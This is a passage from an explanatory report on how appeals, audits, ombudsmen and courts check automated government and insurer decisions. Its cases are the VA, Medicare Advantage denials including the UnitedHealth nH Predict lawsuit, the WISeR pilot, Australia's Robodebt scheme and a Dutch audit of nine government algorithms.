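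Neither rate shows whether AI helped, because both combine claims handled in different ways and other things also changed. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that staff face more pressure to work fast than to be accurate. The share of claims the VA denied rose from 35% in the 2024 fiscal year to 39% in late 2025. That may reflect worse decisions or weaker claims. Given the Board's record, an accuracy rate from the VA's own reviewers is not enough to tell which.

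An agency also has to divide its effort between measuring its error rate and finding individual errors. In 2014 GAO found that the VA's benefits office was reviewing over 5,000 more claims than it needed for the precision it wanted, which took staff away from targeted reviews of error-prone cases. The housing agency could keep a modest random sample for an unbiased estimate of its overall error rate and use the remaining hours to review the kinds of files that have had errors before.

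To test whether the review works, the agency could have outside reviewers reread a fresh random sample of decisions before and after each repair, using the same definition of an error both times. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases, as the veterans study did, would miss the main benefit, because a repair to shared software improves both groups.

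## Appeals to independent reviewers: Medicare Advantage denials

An appeal is a form of second-degree oversight in which someone affected by a decision chooses to contest it, whereas in sampled review an agency picks the cases. Patients and their doctors often know facts that the first reviewer missed, and they have a strong reason to point them out. Health insurance for older Americans is a good case for studying how well appeals work, because private insurers refuse millions of requests a year and patients have five levels of appeal.

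### How private Medicare plans refuse care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each treatment. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer that spends less on care keeps more of the money.

Insurers control spending partly through prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Almost all of the 33 million members need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers also review care that has already started, and can stop paying for a nursing facility once they decide that a patient no longer needs daily skilled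 care.

One tool insurers have used is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The former insurance executive Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the software compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care she will need.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients through their stay. They may approve more care but may not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is still necessary, one of about 122 doctors decides. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for each patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the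 case.

Even on this account, the forecast can affect who loses coverage. Suppose the software predicts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip, and her coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A doctor who never sees the forecast might end her coverage on day 18. If the software had predicted 30 days, the doctor might not have looked at her case until much later.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

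Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter. In November 2023, the estates of Lokken and another member, Dale Tetzloff, sued. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used software called nH Predict to refuse care despite knowing it had a 90% error rate, and that the company relied on the low appeal rate, about 0.2% of policyholders.

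Both percentages need careful interpretation. As Potter points out, the 90% is the share of contested denials that were reversed, so it is weak evidence about the denials nobody contested. The 0.2% is far below the 11.5% of prior authorisation denials that were appealed in KFF's data for 2024, though KFF's figure covers all kinds of service. McKnight's reported that Lokken and Tetzloff both appealed and lost.

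The plaintiffs' case also draws on an investigation by the medical news site STAT. According to Potter's summary, internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, although the target may have applied to averages over many patients. If the report is accurate, coordinators had a strong incentive to treat the forecast as a limit.

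UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It maintains that only doctors refuse care, and that they consider each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a 2024 Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but it cannot isolate the software's effect because naviHealth's staff took over reviews at the same time. The company also says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, which provide some post-acute care.

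No court has decided which side is right. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that federal Medicare law blocked most of the claims, but it allowed two contract claims to continue. The company had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court has to establish whether they did.

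In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed and used nH Predict, how it assessed and disciplined coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. The company does not have to disclose the source code. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members, and set the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may change, because in September the court moved one deadline and told both sides to propose changes to the others, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

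### The five levels of appeal

Medicare law normally requires patients to finish the appeals process before they sue. Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* that none of the plaintiffs had done so. The judge excused them because he found that they had suffered irreparable injury and that continuing the appeals process would have been futile.

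The full process for a Medicare Advantage member looks like this:

| Level | Who decides | Time to appeal | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The insurer, through someone who did not make the first decision | 65 days from the date of the notice | 72 hours if urgent, 30 days for other care the patient has not yet received, 60 days for payment |
| 2. Independent review entity | A contractor working for the Medicare agency | None needed: the insurer must forward any denial it upholds | The same limits as level 1 |
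| 3. Hearing | An administrative law judge in the federal health department | 60 days, if about $200 or more is at stake | No fixed limit |
| 4. Medicare Appeals Council | A separate body in the same department | 60 days | No fixed limit |
| 5. Federal district court | A judge outside the department | 60 days, if about $2,000 or more is at stake | No fixed limit |

Review has no independence from the insurer until the second level of appeal. Automatic forwarding to that level matters because a sick person who has just lost the first appeal does not have to fill in another form.

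Patients in Lokken's position can take a faster route. When an insurer stops paying for a nursing facility, the patient must receive notice at least two days before coverage ends. She has until noon on the day before it ends to contact an outside body called a quality improvement organisation, which normally rules by the end of the day after it receives her records. According to UnitedHealth's court filing, the patient gets a detailed explanation of the decision only if she appeals. She therefore has a day or so, often while ill, to decide whether to contest reasons she has not yet seen in full.

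A patient who stays while she appeals also takes a financial risk. At a hypothetical $400 a day for a bed, she will owe $12,000 if she stays 30 more days and loses. Someone who can't afford that may go home even if her case is strong.

### What the overturn rate leaves out

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (roughly 470,000), and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (roughly 380,000).

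These figures come from the first level of appeal, where the insurer reviews its own decision. The widely cited 80% overturn rate is therefore the share of appealed decisions that insurers themselves reverse, not the share that an independent reviewer finds wrong.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. If patients appeal 10% of them and win 80% of the appeals, the insurer corrects 80 denials, or 8% of the total. The 80% overturn rate doesn't show how many of the other 900 denials were wrong, because nobody reviewed them again. If they were as weak as the appealed ones, 720 would be wrong. If patients appealed only when they had a strong case, the number might be 45.

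Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those whose requests were denied, and it is hard to guess how they differ from the rest. Doctors probably put their effort into the cases they expect to win, which raises the overturn rate. But patients who are confused, alone or very ill may not appeal even the worst decisions. A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later.

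Some evidence suggests that many unappealed denials would be reversed on appeal. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If only the earlier appellants had good cases, the reversal rate should have fallen sharply as appeals increased. This evidence is weak, though, because the mix of services and insurers may have changed over those years.

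In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department published a review of a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. Given the sample size, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. In some cases the insurer had applied stricter clinical criteria than Medicare's, and in others it had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. The inspector general also found that 18% of refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received were wrong.

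If the 2019 error rate of 13% had applied to the 4.1 million denials of 2024, about 530,000 of them would have been wrong. Treating the 80% overturn rate as an error rate would give 3.3 million.

Together, the two sources allow a rough estimate of how many wrongful denials appeals miss. In 2019, appeals reversed about 6% of denials. Even if every reversal had corrected a denial that the inspector general would have called wrong, another 7% of all denials would have been wrong and left in place. Appeals therefore probably fixed fewer than half of the wrongful denials, and may have fixed far fewer, because some reversals depended on new paperwork.

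In 2018 the inspector general had already reported that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016, but that people appealed only about 1% of all denials, including refusals to pay for past treatment. The report also found that in 2015 government auditors had cited 45% of the insurer contracts they examined for sending denial letters with incomplete or incorrect information. Patients who receive such letters may not know what they have to prove to win an appeal.

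Comparing insurers by denial rate can be misleading. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers in KFF's data, while Humana denied 5.8%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Humana 2.2, so each denied about 13 requests per 100 members. An insurer's denial rate rises when it stops requiring approval for routine services, even if it denies no more requests than before. By the same calculation, Centene denied about 36 requests per 100 members, and it reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. Centene would be a sensible choice for the government's next random sample, though these figures don't prove that its other denials were wrong.

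### The backlog at the third level

Delays were worst at the hearings before administrative law judges. Filings grew about tenfold between 2010 and 2014, to more than 400,000 a year, while judges could decide fewer than 100,000. The growth came mainly from hospitals in traditional Medicare. The government had hired private auditors to find improper payments and paid them a share of what they recovered. The auditors rejected large numbers of past hospital bills, and the hospitals appealed.

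In traditional Medicare, the law gives a judge 90 days to decide an appeal. By 2015 nearly 900,000 were waiting, at least nine years' work at the existing pace. The average wait later passed three years.

The American Hospital Association sued in 2014. In December 2016 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the health department to clear the appeals backlog by the end of 2020. An appeals court threw out the order the following year because the judge had not established that the department could lawfully comply. The department had argued that it could comply only by settling claims in bulk, whether or not they were valid.

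By November 2018, when Boasberg issued a new order, the queue had shrunk to about 427,000. He required the department to cut it by 19% by the end of fiscal 2019, 49% by the end of fiscal 2020 and 75% by the end of fiscal 2021, and to eliminate it by the end of fiscal 2022. The department more or less met the 2022 deadline.

The backlog shrank partly because the hearing office hired many more judges after Congress increased its budget by about 70% in 2018. The department also reduced new filings by restricting what the private auditors could review, and it settled many hospital claims without a hearing, in one early offer for 68% of their value. Such settlements shorten the queue without correcting wrong decisions. Under that offer, hospitals lost about a third of what they were owed for valid claims and received about two-thirds of the value of invalid claims, for which they were owed nothing.

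Most of this delay fell on hospitals that had already treated their patients. The hearing office gave priority to appeals from patients, so a Medicare Advantage member would usually not have waited behind half a million hospital bills. But AI-assisted decisions could cause a similar backlog. The auditors could reject bills much faster than judges could hear appeals, and software can speed up refusals even more. An appeal system designed for the old volume would then fall behind, even if every judge in it did good work.

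Since January 2026, insurers have had 7 days to answer an ordinary prior authorisation request, down from 14.

### Rules that a clinician must decide

Much of the regulation introduced since the lawsuit began concerns who makes the first decision. Federal rules already required a doctor or another suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials made on medical grounds. In February 2024 the Medicare agency added that an insurer may not end a patient's post-acute care solely because an algorithm has predicted how long she will stay.

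Several states went further by restricting how medical denials are made. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves them for licensed professionals. A Texas law of September 2025 bars automated systems from making them, and an Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each one personally. But federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage in this way, so these laws mostly protect people with other insurance. In an April 2025 rule, the Medicare agency decided not to adopt AI safeguards it had proposed for Medicare Advantage, but it did strengthen appeals. The rule confirmed that patients can contest decisions insurers make during treatment, and it limited insurers' freedom to reopen hospital admissions they had already approved.

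A duty to have a clinician decide restores front-line review, with all the weaknesses that Green found in it. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, suggests that such a duty might achieve little. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used software to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the suit. If the allegation is true, a doctor made every decision in the same sense that the caseworker in the invented housing case made his. UnitedHealth's defence is also that doctors already make the decisions. Insurers would find it harder to comply in name only with a rule that they must test their doctors with planted errors.

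### WISeR, a pilot that pays reviewers for savings

In January 2026 the Medicare agency extended AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare through a six-state pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers treatments the agency considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and certain skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the requests.

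Hanson writes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard is a weak deterrent because the pilot only takes back the company's payment when a denial is reversed. Suppose again that patients appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of the appeals. A company that refuses 100 valid requests then keeps its payment for 92 of them. Wrongful denials would stop being profitable only if each reversal carried a penalty of at least 11.5 times the payment (0.92 ÷ 0.08). The private auditors also had to return their fee when they lost an appeal, yet appeals of their denials still filled the hearing office's queue.

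Appealing is also harder than in Medicare Advantage. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence but can't appeal the refusal itself. To appeal, the doctor has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare and wait for the claim to be rejected. Few doctors will want to risk going unpaid for an expensive implant.

The first study of the pilot's results appeared in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that over the pilot's first six months, use of steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not in Medicare, so the drop among patients the pilot covers may have been larger.

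The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* makes clear that the researchers could not determine whether the missing care was needed. Levin-Scherz regards all the targeted services as low-value care, though he accepts that some patients might benefit. If he is right, a 20% fall might be mostly good news. But the same fall would appear if the companies had refused requests at random, or if doctors had stopped making requests because the process was too much trouble, in which case their patients would have no denial to appeal.

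Records from the pilot suggest that some of the fall came from delay and confusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for about 1,000 pages of these records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records document widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. The group opposes the programme's secrecy and may have stressed the worst cases, but Hanson reports that the Medicare agency also raised concerns, writing to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

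The agency could see all of a company's decisions together, so it noticed the odd patterns behind those letters within weeks. Appeals had little chance of revealing them that quickly, because few patients could have received treatment, had a bill rejected and contested it by then.

### Whether insurers learn from losing

Insurers have reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in every year since 2019. If insurers had studied their reversals and changed their first decisions to match, that rate should have fallen. The steady rate suggests that few did, or at least that any changes were too small to show in the totals. No study described here has directly tested whether an insurer that loses an appeal decides the next similar request differently.

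Insurers have little financial reason to correct the mistakes that appeals reveal. An insurer that reverses a wrongful denial pays only what it already owed. If 100 members are each wrongly denied a $10,000 treatment and eight win on appeal, the insurer pays $80,000 and keeps $920,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. A decision in a patient's favour also applies only to her case, so the insurer does not have to search its other denials for the same mistake.

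Medicare's star ratings, which affect insurers' bonus payments, can fail to reflect an insurer's initial decisions. The ratings have counted how often the independent review entity agrees with an insurer, but that entity receives only denials the insurer has already upheld on appeal. An insurer can therefore protect its score by approving treatment for everyone who appeals while still denying the same treatment to everyone else.

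Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often, KFF reports. Insurers would then finally face a consequence for reversals. The penalty could also tempt them to uphold bad denials at the first level of appeal, but those cases would go automatically to the independent reviewer, so the penalty should be based on reversals at both levels.

Lawsuits can challenge the process itself. In a similar case about nH Predict, the *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Humana states that the plaintiffs are contesting how the insurer makes decisions, not any single denial. A win could change how the insurer treats every member. But the UnitedHealth case, which began after Lokken died, has already taken three years without a ruling on the facts.

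Public reporting may work sooner. Since 2026, insurers have had to publish the share of requests they approve, deny, and approve after an appeal. The Medicare agency is also testing data collection by type of service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. These data could show, for example, that an insurer reverses nearly all of its appealed nursing-home denials. The agency could then have doctors review a random sample of that insurer's nursing-home denials that nobody appealed.

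## Public watchdogs: Robodebt in Australia, with a Dutch comparison

Most appeals correct one decision at a time. Ombudsmen, courts and public inquiries can examine a whole practice, and some can start without a complaint. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated rule, later nicknamed Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Several outside bodies examined the rule or individual debts during those years, but nearly five years passed between the first warning from government lawyers and the government's decision to stop.

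The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of the chapters.

### How the rule created false debts

Australians on income support have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. Employers report the same earnings to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two sets of figures to find people who might have under-reported. Staff then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

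Robodebt removed most of this work. A computer divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered. If the recipient did not go online and explain the difference, the system treated the average as real income, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The system used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, so anyone with a calculator could have repeated its sums.

Suppose a casual hotel worker earns $1,300 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then gets no shifts for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, correctly reporting no earnings. The hotel keeps her on its books and reports $16,900 for the year, an average of $650 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment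 of $275 a fortnight, or (650 − 100) × 0.5. It bills her $3,575 for the 13 fortnights and adds a penalty of $357.50, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits work irregular hours. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the government summary. The department therefore had evidence against the method before Cabinet approved it. Some of the differences may have been small, so the figure does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

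The hotel worker could disprove the debt with payslips, but the department might ask for them five years later, and its website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

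After a public outcry, the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This brought back some front-line review, but staff applied the same rule. Over the next three financial years, about 52% to 66% of debt calculations still used averaging.

### Legal advice the departments could set aside

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a memo saying that the proposal would need new legislation. By early March the draft Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed. Approval before use failed as a check because most of the ministers who gave it did not know what they were approving.

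Lawyers could only advise, and the departments decided what happened to the advice. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for a legal opinion on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the permanent head stopped this work because she feared the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. In the same month, a Social Services lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". She cited no legislation or court ruling, and the Commission concluded that a colleague had pressured her.

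Outside advisers had little more influence. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report in 2017, but Human Services never took delivery of it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version. Averaging continued for another 15 months. An outside firm may be more willing than an employee to give unwelcome advice, but the client still decides who reads it.

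### The Ombudsman's two investigations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about federal agencies and can also open investigations on its own initiative. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In January 2017, amid widespread media reports of wrong debts, it began to investigate Robodebt. Human Services had just paused the online system to make improvements.

The Ombudsman's staff asked whether averaging was lawful. Social Services sent them the new advice supporting it and withheld the 2014 advice. But Human Services had separately given them the 2015 memo, which mentioned the need for legislation, so the staff asked again. This time Social Services handed over the 2014 advice, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns in that advice. The head of Social Services also assured the Ombudsman in writing, without checking, that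 the system was lawful.

By March 2017, the Ombudsman had two contradictory legal opinions from the same department. It could have commissioned an independent opinion or recommended that the department put the question to a tribunal. Instead, in its April report, it did not question whether the law allowed averaging. It identified many practical problems but concluded that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. In the hotel worker's case, only the arithmetic was accurate, since $16,900 divided by 26 is $650 but she never earned that amount in any fortnight.

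The Ombudsman's staff had examined the system's rules, so they did not rely entirely on the departments' account. Recalculating a few randomly chosen debts from payslips would have revealed more. If 95% of averaged debts differed from the correct amount, the chance that three chosen at random would all match is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Human Services restarted the system, and ministers used the report to answer critics, including a Senate committee that had made adverse findings. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". This extra layer of review was probably worse than none, because it made an unlawful system easier to defend.

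The Ombudsman had another chance to address the scheme's legality in 2019, when a draft of its follow-up report included a section on the subject. On 8 March the new head of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain", and within five days the Ombudsman agreed to remove the section. On 27 March the department head received draft advice from the government's own lawyers that undermined what she had written, but she did not correct it. The Ombudsman published the report without the section.

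In 2023 the Royal Commission found that Social Services officials had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also referred six people involved in the scheme for investigation of possible corruption. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager who had misled Social Services staff during work on the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and cleared four others. The Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because important admissions to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

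### Tribunal members who ruled against averaging

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At the first level, a member heard the case in private, normally without anyone from the department present. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it.

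On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, the law professor Terry Carney ruled as a tribunal member that averaging was unlawful. He had asked Human Services to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but the department left two questions unanswered and did not attend. Its lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, yet the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

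Human Services could do this because the ruling settled only one person's debt. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but Human Services did not pass them on as it should have. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the next person to challenge a debt had no way of knowing that others had won. An appeal would have taken the case to the second level, where the tribunal usually published its decisions. Kyrou reports an internal recommendation from May 2018 not to appeal one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

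As with Medicare Advantage denials, most people never appealed, and the debt notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 900 people who later received refunds.

Carney had more influence once he could argue in public. In April 2018, after leaving the tribunal, he published an article criticising the scheme. Another tribunal member relied on it in a decision against averaging, and together the article and decision led Social Services to commission the Clayton Utz opinion.

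### The Federal Court

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with help from legal aid lawyers, asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. A judgment would have been public, and the government could not have confined it to her debt alone. The government's lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove that she owed anything. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without defending the method in court. It had done the same in the tribunal, where it conceded individual debts but kept using averaging.

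But it did decide to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior specialist legal adviser. Preparing the request took five months, during which Deanna Amato brought a second case. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. The minister did not hear of this opinion for another five weeks. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

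Eight days later the court declared, with both sides' consent, that averaged income could not establish Amato's debt, according to a later Ombudsman's report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021). The question never went to a full trial. The prospect of a public ruling was enough to make the government get the authoritative advice it had avoided for years, and to act on it nine months after Masterton went to court.

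The court's power to make a binding ruling was decisive, but that power alone would not have helped the Ombudsman in April 2017, because the Ombudsman had concluded that the debts were accurate and would have had no reason to halt the scheme. Carney had already reached the right conclusion, but he had authority over only one debt.

### The Royal Commission and the cost

The Royal Commission began work in August 2022, too late to halt the scheme, which the government had closed more than two years earlier. It could recommend reforms and refer individuals to other authorities. It also had strong powers to gather evidence, which it used to obtain more than 958,000 documents and testimony from 115 witnesses. Emails and drafts among the documents showed that Social Services had given the Ombudsman a false explanation.

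The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the Royal Commission's overview. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who had paid nothing before the government cancelled their debts. Budget papers had predicted savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

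The worst harm, which these figures leave out, was the deaths of people caught up in the scheme. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The government settled a class action for $112 million in November 2020. The victims' lawyers later reopened the case using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A court approved the deal in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That total appears to include the cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect.

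About 125,000 people are due compensation, and the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August 2026 the company that had financed the lawsuit appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### Australian reforms up to 2026

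In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. Two dealt directly with automated decisions. One was for a consistent legal framework for these decisions, under which agencies would make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The other was for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

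Progress on these two has been slow. Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024, but the change only requires organisations to explain in their privacy policies, from December 2026, how they use computer programs to make significant decisions, which is much less than an audit. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

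Reform of the older watchdogs has gone further. The Royal Commission recommended that officials be legally required to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that agencies' legal divisions oversee replies to the Ombudsman. It also recommended that agencies attach any advice about the need for legislation to their Cabinet proposals. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman. Officials now take a greater risk if they withhold legal advice, but the Ombudsman still depends on agencies to accept its recommendations.

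The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced its predecessor in 2024. It must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider, and a revived Administrative Review Council can investigate patterns of bad decisions and report on them to Parliament. The council's *Social Security Issues Paper* is an early sign that it is looking at benefits.

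Kyrou, the tribunal's president, believes that with these powers it would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He is judging his own institution, and he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton. The duty to report systemic problems may therefore matter more than the panel, because settling one case would not hide hundreds of similar ones from the tribunal.

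### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is a public auditor that examines central government for parliament. Despite its name, it does not try cases, and like Australia's Ombudsman it can only recommend changes. Its work on algorithms followed a court ruling described in its *Understanding algorithms*. In February 2020, Dutch judges found that the law behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to detect fraud, violated citizens' privacy rights.

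The auditors found in 2021 that ministers needed to scrutinise complex algorithms more closely and that the government had no common set of basic requirements. They therefore wrote such a set themselves after consulting many government organisations. The set covers management and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics, and it ties each audit question to a specific risk. Agencies can also use it to check themselves.

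*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) used a risk analysis to choose one algorithm from each of nine organisations. Some were simple, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of a decision themselves, for instance on housing benefit. The Dutch standards could have covered a simple system like Robodebt, which a watchdog that looked only at advanced AI would have ignored.

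Six of the nine Dutch government algorithms audited failed to meet the basic requirements, according to *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Dutch law gives the auditors access to government records, so they could look for evidence that each control existed. The police, for example, were not checking their crime prediction system for bias. The office responsible for passport photos could not itself verify that a contractor's algorithm judged the photos correctly. If the auditors had only asked whether these systems worked well, both organisations might have said yes in good faith, because neither had the information to know otherwise.

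The auditors chose the nine algorithms by risk, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate the failure rate across government. An algorithm that failed a requirement also did not necessarily make wrong decisions. To find out how often it did, someone would have to compare its results with correct answers, as with the payslips in Australia.

One agency, the Social Insurance Bank, stopped using its algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned that this had risks too, since staff would have more manual work and receive fewer alerts about possible misuse.

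The recommendations had a limited effect across government, and careful assessment was still not routine after two published reports. In October 2024 the auditors found that Dutch government bodies were using or had tested 433 AI systems, and that about half lacked a proper risk assessment. Only 5% were in the public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). These were mostly different systems from the nine in the earlier audit, so the figures do not show whether the six agencies fixed their faults.

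A Dutch-style audit of Robodebt in 2016 might well have found the 2014 legal advice and the comparison with manual calculations, because both were in the departments' files. But an auditor who focused on whether the software applied its rules correctly could have made the same mistake as the Ombudsman. Even if the audit had revealed that the scheme was unlawful, the minister could still have rejected its recommendations.

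One remedy would be to let an auditor who finds a serious fault ask a court to suspend the system. Suspending Robodebt would have cost the government little, because it could have collected any genuine debts later. But suspending a system that pays benefits could leave people without money for food or rent, so the court might instead order the agency to keep paying while staff check the disputed cases by hand.

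## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Unlike the Netherlands Court of Audit, many private auditors depend for their income on the organizations they examine. A company that needs an audit of its accounts, factories or software usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Even when nobody offers a bribe, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a client by reporting a serious fault and gain others through a reputation for leniency.

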